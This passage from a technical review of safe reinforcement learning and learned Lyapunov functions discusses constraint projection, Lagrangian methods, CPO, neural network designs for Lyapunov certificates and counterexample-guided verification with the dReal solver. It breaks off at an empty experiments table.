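These limits are loose by everyday safety standards. The cheetah is allowed to exceed its speed limit on a quarter of its steps. In Ant-Gather with DDPG, the limit of 10 is higher than the initial number of bombs, so it can constrain the agent only if bombs reappear.

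In averages over 10 runs per setting, the projection methods quickly brought the constraint cost below the limit, while the unconstrained algorithms exceeded it and the Lagrangian method hovered around it. Results for individual tasks were less uniform. In Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned far more return than the projection methods but exceeded the limit more often, and with PPO it roughly matched them in both return and constraint satisfaction. On the other three tasks, with DDPG it earned much less return than at least one projection method, and with PPO it exceeded the limit during training.

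Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the constraint less. DDPG mostly learned faster than PPO but controlled the constraint cost less well, because it trained on old data from policies that behaved differently from the current one.

Chow and colleagues compared action projection with CPO only indirectly, using their own PPO version of parameter projection in place of the original algorithm. This version has the same constraint but lacks CPO's line search, which checks a proposed update and shortens it if necessary. The results therefore can't show whether action projection would also beat the original CPO.

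### Driving a robot through an office

In the last test, a wheeled robot had to navigate to a goal without a map. It observed the goal's direction and distance, its own motion and 64 distance readings from a laser scanner, and set its forward and turning speeds five times a second. The constraint cost depended on the robot's speed during collisions, with a limit of 100 on the total. Chow and colleagues limited the total so that the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it, although a total does not distinguish one hard collision from several light ones.

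The robot trained in a simulated space of 22 × 18 metres, with goals 5 to 10 metres away. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached its goal before using up the collision limit. The projection methods succeeded more often than the unconstrained and Lagrangian versions of DDPG. They also did so in a larger space of 60 × 47 metres with goals up to 15 metres away, though every method succeeded less often as distances grew. But in training, all the methods ended with an average constraint cost above 100. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned functions and randomness in the task, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict.

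They then ran the DDPG policy with action projection on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can move at 7 km/h. It drove 500 metres through an office, completing 12 tasks five times each, and avoided fixed obstacles and people. Unlike in simulation, it wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped. When it found no clear path, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past. The test shows that the finished policy transferred to a real building, but it doesn't show safe learning on hardware, because the policy had trained in simulation. They tested no other method on the real robot for comparison.

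### Why exact safety becomes near-satisfaction

The feasibility proof requires the true Q_L at every state, but a learner has only a neural network's estimate, and small errors add up over an episode. In the earlier example, the agent took a riskier action 6 percent of the time because its estimated Q_L was 0.5 higher. If the true difference is 0.6, each step adds 0.036 instead of 0.03 to the expected constraint cost. Over 100 steps the total reaches 5.6, above the limit of 5, although every step passed the learner's test.

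Errors can also come from sources other than the learned estimates. The policy network in safe DQN and safe DPI imitates the constrained solutions imperfectly, and both projection methods use linear approximations that become less accurate as the new policy or action moves away from the baseline. If an update produces an unsafe policy, that policy becomes the next baseline, so the argument that safety carries over from one policy to the next no longer applies.

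The abstract of the 2019 paper described the algorithms as "guaranteeing" near-constraint satisfaction, but the 2020 version changed the word to "enforcing". There, Chow and colleagues state that their algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because they do not explicitly account for approximation error, and that the same applies to CPO and similar methods.

They offer two remedies. If the estimated constraint cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm can ignore the stage cost and reduce only the constraint cost until the policy is safe again. This limits how long a violation lasts but does not prevent it. The designer can also train with a stricter limit, such as 4.5 instead of 5. In the example, this lowers ε to 0.025 and the probability of the riskier action to 5 percent, so the true total is exactly 5 despite the error. But a designer who doesn't know the size of the error can't tell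 how much margin to leave. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh later added uncertainty estimates to the approach in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021).

### Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization

The Lagrangian method needs neither a safe baseline nor a function L, and it can extend almost any learning algorithm, but λ rises only after the agent has broken the limit. After each batch of data, λ rises in proportion to how far the constraint cost exceeds the limit. *RECREG* (2026), which uses Lagrangian methods as baselines, sets the step size for λ to 0.01 and starts λ at 10 or 100. Under plain gradient ascent, a policy that exceeds its limit by 3 then raises λ by only 0.03 per update, so λ takes more than 300 updates to go from 10 to 20. A high starting value makes early violations less likely but can make learning very slow.

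The discrete-action version of Chow and colleagues' method can also use a multiplier, but it computes a separate one for each state directly from the constraint. With a small term that rewards randomness, the action probabilities are proportional to exp(−(Q + λQ_L)/τ), where Q is the future stage cost and τ sets the amount of randomness. A numerical search finds the λ that satisfies the constraint at each state, so λ does not need hundreds of updates to adjust. However, λ is only as accurate as the estimate of Q_L.

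CPO also computes its update from the constraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simplified version. If Δ is the change in the policy's weights, CPO chooses it to

maximize gᵀΔ, subject to D + bᵀΔ ≤ d₀ and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of the reward and the constraint cost, D is the current constraint cost, and H measures how much a change in the weights alters the policy's behaviour. The bound δ keeps the update small, and a line search then checks it. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), CPO was the first general-purpose method with a theoretical guarantee that the policy nearly satisfies the constraints at each update. An update can exceed the limit only by an error term that shrinks with the square of the update's size.

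CPO needs fresh data from the current policy, whereas projection can also use DDPG's stored data. Reusing data means the agent has to collect less, but benchmarks suggest that it makes constraints harder to meet. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of operations research problems, found CPO, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian the most stable overall. All three use fresh data and small updates. The Lagrangian versions of DDPG and SAC, which reuse old data, were less consistent. Chow and colleagues had earlier seen the same difference between DDPG and PPO.

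*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared CPO with PPO-Lagrangian, using a cost limit of 0.5 and three runs per task. On two simple tasks, CPO found the optimal policy and stayed roughly within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian did not converge, probably because its multiplier adapted too slowly. On several other tasks, neither method converged within a million steps.

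In *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit for long stretches of training. A limit on average cost also does not ensure that every episode is safe. *SB-TRPO* (2025) measured the share of episodes that were safe throughout. Across seven simulated tasks, it ranged from 45 to 86 percent for PPO-Lagrangian and from 33 to 89 percent for TRPO-Lagrangian.

Apart from *SafeOR-Gym*, these comparisons come from papers that propose a competing method, so their authors had less reason to tune CPO and the Lagrangian methods well. Still, the comparisons consistently show that Lagrangian methods are weak during training, which fits how the multiplier works. The results are also relevant to parameter projection, which shares CPO's constraint, but they provide little evidence about action projection.

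For physical systems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises against treating a Lagrangian method as a hard safety filter (a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions) and notes that these systems often need further safeguards during training and use. Action projection resembles such a filter because it corrects every action, but it enforces an estimated limit on average future cost, so even an error-free version would allow some episodes to exceed the limit.

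## Network designs for Lyapunov functions

Chow and colleagues limited expected harm, but proving that the system settles requires a function that decreases at every step. Berkenkamp and colleagues took this function as given. A neural network can instead learn one whose level sets fit the true region of attraction.

### Level sets of the wrong shape

If the cube in the running example is replaced with a square, the system becomes x′ = 1.5x + x² + u. Under u = −x the closed loop is x′ = x(0.5 + x), and the state converges from everywhere between −1 and 0.5. The level sets of V = x² extend equally far on both sides of zero, so they can't go past 0.5 on the right or −0.5 on the left. They have to exclude −0.8, even though V decreases there (the next state is 0.24), because any level set that contains −0.8 also contains 0.8, and from there the state grows forever.

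An asymmetric function works better, such as V(x) = x² for positive states and x²/4 for negative ones. This V decreases everywhere between −1 and 0.5 except at the origin, and its level sets with c < 0.25 fill the whole interval.

With several state variables, the level sets of a quadratic function are ellipsoids, and the true region of attraction rarely has that shape. Energy functions follow the physics more closely but may not decrease under the controller in use. In *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems*, Demirhan Coskun, Coskun and colleagues studied a pendulum that an LQR controller with limited torque holds upright. Their energy term, which measures how much the pendulum's energy must change, fails the descent condition because LQR minimizes a different quantity. Adding a multiple of LQR's quadratic cost fixed this. Across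 nine combinations of pendulum and torque limit, the sum gave larger regions overall than the quadratic alone. They found the level sets by random sampling, which can miss a violation, and they had to know the energy formula and tune the multiplier by hand.

Neural networks need no such formula. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, measured how much of the true region a small network could certify, compared with a sixth-degree polynomial from sum-of-squares software:

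| System | Polynomial | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, mild nonlinearity | 94.10% | 94.78% |
| Van der Pol oscillator, strong nonlinearity | 70.93% | 85.21% |
| Two-machine power system | 18.53% | 82.34% |

The network helps most on the power system, whose equations contain sines that the polynomial method has to approximate, and makes little difference where the polynomial already fits.

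To fit the shape of the region of attraction, Liu and colleagues add up ‖x‖² over the whole trajectory from each state. This total is finite inside the region and infinite outside. Applying tanh to it gives a function W that approaches 1 at the boundary, so level sets just below 1 nearly fill the region. The network learns W from simulated trajectories and from Zubov's equation, a differential equation that W satisfies.

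Using networks this way dates from the 1990s. Prokhorov proposed a "Lyapunov machine" in 1994, and Ferreira and Krogh (1997), in *Using Neural Networks to Estimate Regions of Stability*, estimated stability regions from data. Prokhorov and Feldkamp (1998), in *Analyzing for Lyapunov stability with adaptive critics*, trained a critic, a network that estimates future cost, to approximate a Lyapunov function. They then analysed the critic numerically to find where the closed loop was stable.

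### A network that is zero only at the origin

An ordinary network can output negative values, or zero at states other than the target. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, ruled this out through the structure of the network. Their candidate is

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x),

the squared length of a vector of features φ(x) that a network computes. A sum-of-squares polynomial has the same form, but there an engineer picks the features in advance.

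A squared length is never negative, so v is positive away from the origin as long as φ maps only the origin to zero. This holds if no layer turns a non-zero vector into zero. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and applies an activation function to every entry, with no constant term. Two precautions are enough:

- *Activation.* The common ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, so Richards and colleagues use functions such as tanh or the leaky ReLU, which are zero only at zero.
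- *Matrix.* A matrix that shrinks its input always sends some non-zero vectors to zero, as adding two numbers does to (1, −1). No layer may therefore have fewer units than the one before. The top block of each matrix has the form GᵀG + εI with ε > 0. For any vector z, zᵀ(GᵀG + εI)z = ‖Gz‖² + ε‖z‖², which is zero only if z is zero.

The lopsided function above is the smallest useful example. It is the square of a single leaky ReLU unit that passes positive inputs unchanged and halves negative ones.

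So v is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere and locally Lipschitz for every setting of the weights. The structure does not guarantee descent, so Richards and colleagues check for it after each round of training with the Lipschitz grid test from the 2017 method. As before, this test cannot verify descent close to the origin.

### Training by classification

If the true region of attraction were known, training would be a classification problem. States inside it get the label y = +1 and states outside get −1, and the level set v ≤ c* should separate the two, where c* is a fixed constant. A state on the wrong side adds

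max(0, −y(c* − v(x)))

to the training loss. States labelled +1 also add λ·max(0, v(x′) − v(x)), a penalty for breaking the descent condition.

Since the region is unknown, the algorithm extends its estimate step by step:

1. Find the largest level set v ≤ c that passes the grid test.
2. Sample states from a larger level set, v ≤ αc, with α > 1.
3. Simulate the closed loop from each of these states for T steps. If the state ends up in the certified set, it will converge, so label it +1. Otherwise label it −1.
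4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and start again.

In the example with v = x², the certified set ends at ±0.5, where v equals c* = 0.25, and α = 4 extends the sampling to ±1. The state −0.8 gets the label +1 because it moves to 0.24, inside the certified set. The state 0.8 moves to 1.04 and gets −1. At −0.8, v is 0.64, which exceeds c* and adds the difference of 0.39 to the loss. Halving the slope of the leaky ReLU on the negative side lowers v there to 0.16 and removes this loss without changing v at 0.8.

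A safe state that needs more than T steps to return is wrongly labeled unsafe. These errors may make the region smaller than it could be, but they cannot make it too large, because the region must still pass the grid test. The simulations start outside the certified set, so they have to run on a model rather than on the machine.

Richards and colleagues tried this on a simulated inverted pendulum under an LQR controller, with limited torque and time steps of 0.01 seconds. The network had three layers of 64 tanh units. After 18 updates of 10 gradient steps each, the certified set covered most of the true region, and that share was approaching 1. They had estimated the true region by simulating from every state on a grid. LQR's quadratic function and a sixth-degree polynomial both certified less, but the polynomial was at a disadvantage because the software had computed it for a pendulum without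 a torque limit.

The certified set grew unevenly, shrinking when an update violated the descent condition, usually near the origin, where v is almost flat. To counter this, Richards and colleagues used a large penalty, λ = 1,000, and divided it by v(x) to give more weight to states near the origin. They did not prove that the set eventually fills the true region, and the pendulum has only two state variables.

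### Other ways to guarantee positivity

Later designs place fewer restrictions on the layers. *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) uses

V(x) = |h(x) − h(0)| + γ‖x‖²,

where h can be any network and γ is a small positive number. Its tests included synthetic systems with 10 and 30 state variables, though the evidence for the largest consists of plots of V and its derivative on two-dimensional slices.

Another option is a quadratic form whose matrix depends on the state, V(x) = xᵀP(x)x. If a network outputs a matrix M(x) and P(x) = εI + M(x)ᵀM(x), then V is at least ε‖x‖² for any weights. Unlike a quadratic with constant P, V can have level sets that are not ellipsoids.

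Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, uses a related form that also secures descent near the origin. It starts from a function V₀ that already proves stability close to the target, and multiplies it by the exponential of a network N:

V(x) = V₀(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)).

If V₀ is xᵀPx, then V is a quadratic form with the state-dependent matrix P·exp(N(x) − N(0)). In continuous time, V decreases wherever V̇₀ + V₀(∇N·f) is negative. For a system with a stable linear approximation and a quadratic V₀, V̇₀ shrinks like ‖x‖² near the origin, while the network's term, V₀(∇N·f), shrinks like ‖x‖³. For any network weights, the negative V̇₀ therefore outweighs the network's term close enough to the origin, and V decreases there.

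How close x must be to the origin to guarantee descent depends on the slope of the network N. For ẋ = −x and V₀ = x², V̇₀ is −2x². If the slope of N is at most 4, the other term is at most 4|x|³, so descent is guaranteed for |x| < 0.5. If the slope can reach 40, descent is guaranteed only for |x| < 0.05.

Liu proves that for a broad class of systems, such functions can certify sets as close as desired to the full region of attraction. One test system is built around a stable cubic system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, but software still proved that a trained network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on a level set around the origin. For a system with ten state variables, Liu tested about a million random states, half of them inside the proposed level set, and found no violation. Liu describes this result as numerical evidence, not a certificate.

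### Convex networks and stable dynamics models

In the designs so far, the system is fixed and the function is chosen to fit it. In *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, Manek and Kolter (2020) instead learn a model of an unknown system from data and change the model wherever the Lyapunov function would not decrease as required.

One network proposes a direction of motion f̂(x), and another provides V. The model then moves according to

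f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x)·max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

If V already falls at a rate of at least αV, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the correction subtracts just enough of V's gradient from f̂ to make V fall at the rate αV. For example, let V = x² and α = 1, and suppose that at x = 1 the first network outputs f̂ = 0.5, which moves the state away from the origin. The gradient is 2, so the correction is 2 × (1 + 1)/4 = 1 and the model uses f = −0.5. V then changes at the rate 2 × (−0.5) = −1, which equals −αV.

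Models of this kind are stable everywhere, even before training. In a test on a damped pendulum with eight links, the model's prediction error fell towards the end of the simulation, while an ordinary network's error kept rising. But the stability guarantee applies only to the model, so it will predict recovery even when the real machine would fall over.

The correction divides by ‖∇V‖², so it breaks down if the gradient vanishes away from the origin. Manek and Kolter avoid this by making V convex, with its minimum at the origin. Moving straight towards the origin then always lowers V, so the gradient cannot be zero anywhere else. They use an input-convex network, in which the weights between successive layers are non-negative and the activation functions are convex and non-decreasing. Each layer can also take the state as a direct input, with weights of any sign. They shift the network's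 output to zero at the origin and add ε‖x‖² to make V positive elsewhere.

*Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) uses a similar idea in discrete time, shrinking the predicted next state towards the origin until V is low enough. A convex V makes this easy, because multiplying a state by a factor between 0 and 1 multiplies V by at most that factor. If the prediction has V = 6 and the limit is 3.6, a factor of 0.6 is enough. Without convexity, the program has to search for the factor numerically.

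If V is convex, all its level sets are convex too, so they cannot match the shape of a non-convex region of attraction. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) relaxes the convexity requirement by using layers that increase along every ray from the origin. Its level sets can be non-convex, as long as the straight line from each point to the origin stays inside the set.

Manek and Kolter also suggest distorting the state with an invertible function before it enters the convex network. This lets the Lyapunov function take more shapes, but they compute the added term ε‖x‖² from the undistorted state. Where the distortion is strong, the gradient of this term can cancel the network's gradient and create a new point where the total gradient is zero.

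### Spurious critical points

A spurious critical point is a point away from the origin where ∇V = 0. In continuous time, V̇ = ∇V·f(x, u), so V̇ is zero at such a point for every input u. If the system is fixed and only the controller can change, no controller can satisfy the strict descent condition there.

*PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example V = x² + sin²(πx). This function is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, so it meets the conditions that the earlier designs build in. But it also has a local maximum near x = 0.56 and a local minimum near x = 0.90, so a controller that always decreases V moves the state from x = 1 to about 0.90 and leaves it there.

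Training may not reveal the problem. A common loss averages max(0, V̇) over sampled states. If the controller moves the state downhill on both sides of the valley, V̇ is negative at every sample except any exactly at a critical point, where it is zero. The loss is then zero and training stops, although the system settles in the wrong place.

Spurious critical points do less harm outside the level set that a designer wants to certify. In the example, V still works for |x| below about 0.34, where its values are lower than in the valley. In discrete time, a large step could also take the state from the valley to that inner region, but a machine that moves only slightly in each time step cannot make that jump.

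PolarNet prevents such points by making V the squared length of an invertible transformation of the state,

V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², with Ψ(0) = 0.

The gradient of ‖Ψ(x)‖² is 2JᵀΨ(x), where J is the matrix of derivatives of Ψ. Since J is invertible and Ψ(x) is zero only at the origin, the gradient is also zero only at the origin. Richards and colleagues' network has the same form, but its feature vector is usually longer than the state. J then has more rows than columns, so Jᵀ can map a non-zero feature vector to zero, and the gradient can be zero away from the origin.

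To make Ψ invertible, Zhong and colleagues split the state into two parts, a and b. Each layer leaves a unchanged and replaces b with exp(s(a))·b + t(a), where s and t are networks. Because a is unchanged, one can recompute s(a) and t(a) to recover b. The next layer swaps the roles of a and b. The network t has no constant terms, so Ψ maps the origin to zero.

Zhong and colleagues show that this form is hardly a restriction. Every asymptotically stable equilibrium of a system with locally Lipschitz dynamics has a Lyapunov function without spurious critical points. Any such function can be written as ‖Ψ(x)‖² if it curves upwards in every direction at the origin, as x² does but x⁴ does not.

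In one experiment, PolarNet and three older designs were trained to imitate four functions of two variables. All the designs did about equally well on the function with a single minimum. The other three functions have extra minima, which the older designs reproduced and PolarNet did not, as the theory predicts.

Zhong and colleagues then trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V together for an artificial system with two state variables. With an older network, V developed several minima and many trajectories did not reach the origin. When they switched to PolarNet and kept the other settings, the controller stabilized the system throughout the test square. A second training method gave similar results. These tests show that the failure can happen and that PolarNet can prevent it, but not how common the failure is in practice, because the system was built to provoke it.

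They also describe PolarNet as the first network to guarantee a single critical point, but Polyak–Łojasiewicz networks (PLNets), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, already had a non-zero gradient everywhere except at the minimum.

### Learning the function and the controller together

A non-zero gradient is necessary for strict descent but not sufficient. The function must also suit the way the input acts on the system, because the input may not act in the direction of the gradient. Suppose a motor changes only the velocity x₂, so that ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. The function V = x₁² + x₂² has no spurious critical points, but V̇ = 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂u is zero whenever x₂ = 0, whatever the motor does. Adding the term x₁x₂ to V solves the problem. The motor now fails to influence V only where x₂ = −x₁/2, and there V̇ = −0.75x₁², which is negative except at the origin.

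Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, train a control Lyapunov function V and a controller together for systems with known equations of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. V is a PLNet. The controller starts from a linear feedback law that stabilizes the system near the origin, and adds a correction that reduces V wherever this law does not reduce it fast enough. A second network, ω, sets how fast V must decrease. A small constant ε in a denominator of the correction prevents division by zero where the input has no influence on V.

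The training target is a surrogate, an imaginary version of the closed loop that they make stable with Manek and Kolter's correction. A designer can change a learned model this way but cannot change the physics of a real machine. Pauli and Barreau therefore measure how far the real closed loop is from its surrogate,

e(x) = max(0, q(x)·F(x) + ω(x)),

where F is the motion of the real closed loop and q is the gradient of V scaled to length 1. Training adjusts V, ω and the controller to make the average of e² small over sampled states.

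Near the origin, the correction shrinks faster than the linear feedback, so the closed loop is stable there for any weights. The system also converges from every starting state if e(x) < ω(x) everywhere outside a ball in which this local stability is guaranteed. Since ω is positive outside the ball, this inequality is equivalent to the ordinary descent condition, q·F < 0. The surrogate guides training, but descent must still be checked afterwards. Pauli and Barreau checked it on a grid over the training area and found violations only near the origin, but did not verify it formally.

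They tested the method on two simulated systems with two state variables, training with five random seeds. On a system with a destabilizing cubic force, the learned controller brought the state to the origin from all 24 starting points, half of them outside the training area. LQR did so from only 8. On a Van der Pol oscillator, LQR succeeded from 22 of the 24 and the other controllers from all of them, but with very different inputs:

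| Controller for the Van der Pol oscillator | Median settling time | Largest input |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 14.8 s | 16.9 |
| Sontag's formula with a quadratic function | 18.1 s | 41.8 |
| Learned, original descent rate | 6.0 s | 8,614 |
| Learned, lower rate far from the origin | 12.6 s | 28.7 |

Sontag's formula turns a known control Lyapunov function into a controller. Here it uses a quadratic function, which works at every state because the input can cancel the nonlinear force in both test systems. The resulting controller also succeeded from every starting point on the cubic system. The experiments therefore show an advantage over linear feedback, but they do not show that the learned function succeeds where a classical one fails. They also did not limit the input, so the fastest learned controller could require about 500 times LQR's largest input, which few real motors could supply.

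## Training a controller and Lyapunov function on counterexamples

Pauli and Barreau trained a function and a controller together but checked descent only at grid points. Chang, Roohi and Gao had earlier built a stricter check into training in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). After each round of learning, a solver searches a whole region for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. The method adds any it finds to the training data and stops when the solver proves that none remain in the region. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits the 2019 paper with popularizing the joint learning of a Lyapunov function and a controller.

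### The Lyapunov risk

The method works in continuous time, on a system ẋ = f(x, u) whose equations the designer knows. V is an ordinary tanh network, and its structure does not guarantee that it is positive. V has to be smooth because the solver requires an exact formula for V̇ = ∇V·f(x, u(x)), and a ReLU network has kinks where ∇V does not exist.

Training minimizes the empirical Lyapunov risk, an average over N sampled states:

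L = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

The first term penalizes samples where V is negative, the second penalizes samples where V rises, and the last pulls V towards zero at the origin.

The system ẋ = −x + x³ + u, with V = x² on the interval |x| ≤ 1.2, shows how samples can miss a violation. Here V̇ = 2x²(x² − 1) + 2xu. With u = 0, V̇ is negative at the samples 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the risk is zero, although every state with |x| > 1 moves away from the origin. A sample at 1.1, where V̇ is about 0.51, would have revealed the problem. A network that outputs V = 0 everywhere also achieves zero risk, even though it is not a valid Lyapunov function.

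Each gradient step updates the weights of V and the controller's parameters together, because V̇ depends on both. Chang and colleagues start V from random weights but start the controller from the LQR solution, since gradient descent rarely finds a good controller from a random start. In the example, if u = −kx, then V̇ at x = 1.1 is 0.51 − 2.42k, so training on that sample raises k to about 0.21, where V̇ reaches zero.

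The learner produces a policy without ever receiving a reward. It computes V̇ from the equations at sampled states, so it does not have to run the system. *Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling* (2025) likewise contrasts model-free reinforcement learning, where rewards along trajectories guide the search, with an offline search for a policy and a certificate. The Lyapunov risk also does not distinguish among controllers that satisfy the conditions, whereas Perkins and Barto's agents learned which descending controller earned the most reward.

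### The counterexample loop

The solver, dReal, looks for a state in the chosen domain that satisfies

‖x‖² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0).

The bracket is the negation of the Lyapunov conditions, and ε keeps the search away from the origin. The full procedure is:

1. Sample some states, 500 or 1,000 in the experiments.
2. Lower the Lyapunov risk on them by gradient descent.
3. Ask the solver for a violating state.
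4. If it returns one, add it to the samples and go back to step 2. If it proves that there is none, stop.

In the example, the solver can return the counterexample x = 1.1 for the initial controller u = 0. Suppose that training on this state raises k to 0.25. Then V̇ = 2x²(x² − 1.25), which is still positive when |x| is above about 1.118. The solver can therefore return x = 1.15, and k has to rise above about 0.32 to make V̇ negative there. At k = 0.5, V̇ is negative for all nonzero x with |x| below about 1.22. This range covers the whole interval, so the only remaining violation is at the origin.

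Similar loops existed before the 2019 method. According to the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix*, Kapinski and colleagues used counterexamples to refine polynomial Lyapunov functions for systems without a control input. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan learned a control Lyapunov function and then derived a controller from it. The 2019 method learns a neural network V and an explicit controller at the same time.

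Nothing guarantees that the loop ends. The learner can get stuck, or the chosen network may be too small to contain a valid function.

### Proofs and false alarms

A solver of this kind works with intervals instead of single states. It cuts the domain into boxes and computes, for each box, a range that is certain to contain every value of V̇ (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026, *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*). With u = −0.5x, the example has V̇ = x²(2x² − 3). On the box from 1.1 to 1.2, x² lies between 1.21 and 1.44 and 2x² − 3 lies between −0.58 and −0.12, so V̇ lies between −0.84 and −0.14. This one calculation shows that V̇ is negative at every state in the box. If a box's range includes zero, the solver splits the box and tries again.

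This splitting could go on forever at a state where V̇ only just misses zero, and for formulas with sines or tanh no algorithm can settle every case exactly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore defined a weaker task with a tolerance δ. A δ-complete solver gives one of two answers:

- *Unsatisfiable.* No state in the domain satisfies the constraint. For the Lyapunov constraint, this proves that the conditions hold everywhere in the domain outside the excluded ball.
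- *δ-satisfiable.* Some state satisfies a version of the constraint that is looser by δ. That state may be a real violation or a false alarm.

With δ = 0.01, for example, the solver can report x = 0.05 as a violation under the controller u = −0.5x if the excluded ball has a radius below 0.05. V is falling there, since V̇ is −0.0075, but too slowly for the solver to rule out a violation. If ε is 0.04, no state in the interval satisfies the looser constraint, and the solver must return "unsatisfiable". Chang and colleagues therefore recommend a δ much smaller than ε.

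They point out that false alarms cannot make the final proof wrong, because they only add samples. But false alarms can stall the loop. At a falsely reported state, V is positive and V̇ is negative, so the state adds nothing to the Lyapunov risk and does not lead training to change V or the controller. Hu and colleagues' loss avoids this by penalizing V when it is below a small multiple of ‖x‖² and V̇ when it is above minus that multiple. The same margin rules out V = 0. For polynomial systems, *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), which uses a similar loop, can use an exact solver that gives no false alarms.

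### The ball around the origin

V and V̇ are both zero at the origin, so x = 0 always counts as a violation. Interval arithmetic also fails on every box that touches the origin, because the range of V̇ over the box includes 0 however small the box is. On the box from 0 to 0.1, for example, the example system's V̇ lies between −0.03 and 0. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that rounding errors can also give the tiny values near the origin the wrong sign.

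Chang and colleagues therefore exclude the ball ‖x‖² < ε from the check. During training ε is 0.25, a radius of 0.5 by this formula. They then repeat the check with ε at 0.04 or 0.01, a radius of 0.2 or 0.1. In their two-link balancing task the whole domain has a radius of 0.5, so the check during training covers only its outer surface, and the proof depends entirely on the later check.

As with the grid test, descent outside the ball proves only that the state ends up in or near the ball, provided that the level sets involved lie inside the domain. The state may not converge to the origin. For example, take the system ẋ = 0.01x − x³ with V = x². Descent holds wherever |x| > 0.1, so a solver that excludes a ball of radius 0.2 finds no violation, but the origin is unstable and the state settles at 0.1 or −0.1.

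Chang and colleagues regard deviations inside the ball as physically insignificant, which is reasonable for many machines if the ball is small. But their paper also claims that the controlled system is provably stable, which requires a separate argument near the origin. For a similar check, *Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (2024) states the weaker conclusion that trajectories reach a small neighbourhood of the origin.

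The solver does not test whether V(0) = 0 either. With the weights printed in the appendix, the pendulum's V is about 0.21 at the origin, so the network is not strictly a Lyapunov function. The argument outside the ball still holds, because it relies only on V continuing to fall and being unable to fall forever.

*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) checks a different inequality near the origin, so it doesn't need to exclude the ball. In the example, descent means x²(2x² − 3) < 0. Dividing by x² gives 2x² < 3, which becomes 0 < 3 at the origin, so a solver can verify it there. With several state variables there is no x² to divide by, so the method uses a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear approximation and bounds the nonlinear part with the mean value theorem. Verification of Liu's anchored networks also uses a bound on the nonlinear terms near the origin and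 a solver elsewhere.

### Why the certified region is smaller than the domain

Because trajectories can leave the searched domain while V is still falling, the certified region is only a level set of V that fits inside the domain. In the one-dimensional example, the level set x² ≤ 1.44 is the whole interval. For V = x₁² + x₂² on a square, the largest such level set is the inscribed disc, which leaves the corners uncertified.

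The loss can be much greater. Chang and colleagues report that their pendulum function is valid for ‖x‖ ≤ 6, where x contains the angle in radians and the angular velocity. With the printed weights, V is about 0.32 at angle 0 and velocity 6, which is on the edge of the disc, so a level set that stays inside the disc needs a constant below 0.32. But V is 0.45 when the pendulum is at rest at an angle of 1 radian, so no level set inside the disc contains that state, even though the solver checked it.

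The remedy is to make V rise at a similar rate in every direction, so that its level sets fill the disc. Chang and colleagues add the average of ‖xᵢ‖ − αV(xᵢ) to the risk, where α is a tuning parameter. They intend this term to control how fast V grows with distance, but as printed it only rewards large values of V, because ‖xᵢ‖ does not depend on the weights. In their pendulum experiment, adding the term changed the learned controller and enlarged the certified region.

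### Sum-of-squares baselines

Chang and colleagues compared their results with LQR and with sum-of-squares methods. A sum-of-squares program looks for a polynomial V such that V and −V̇ are sums of squared polynomials, which can never be negative. To prove descent only on a region, it may also add squares multiplied by a quantity that is non-negative there. For the example with u = −0.5x,

−V̇ = 3x² − 2x⁴ = 0.12x² + 2x²(1.44 − x²).

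Both terms are non-negative for |x| ≤ 1.2, and they are zero together only at the origin. This identity proves descent on the whole interval, without excluding a ball around the origin. Software finds such identities by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization.

The approach has to approximate sines, and it scales badly. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the size of the program grows roughly like nᵈ. At degree six, going from two state variables to six raises nᵈ from 8 to 216. The programs are also sensitive to rounding errors. Searching for V and the controller together is even harder, because V̇ multiplies the unknown coefficients of one by those of the other, which makes the problem nonconvex.

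Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. The appendix cites a result by Ahmadi and colleagues that the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, even though every trajectory converges to the origin.

### Experiments on four machines

All four experiments are simulations, and the networks are tiny, with six hidden units for the pendulum and four for the two-link balancing task.

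| Task | State variables | Samples | Iterations | Learning time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
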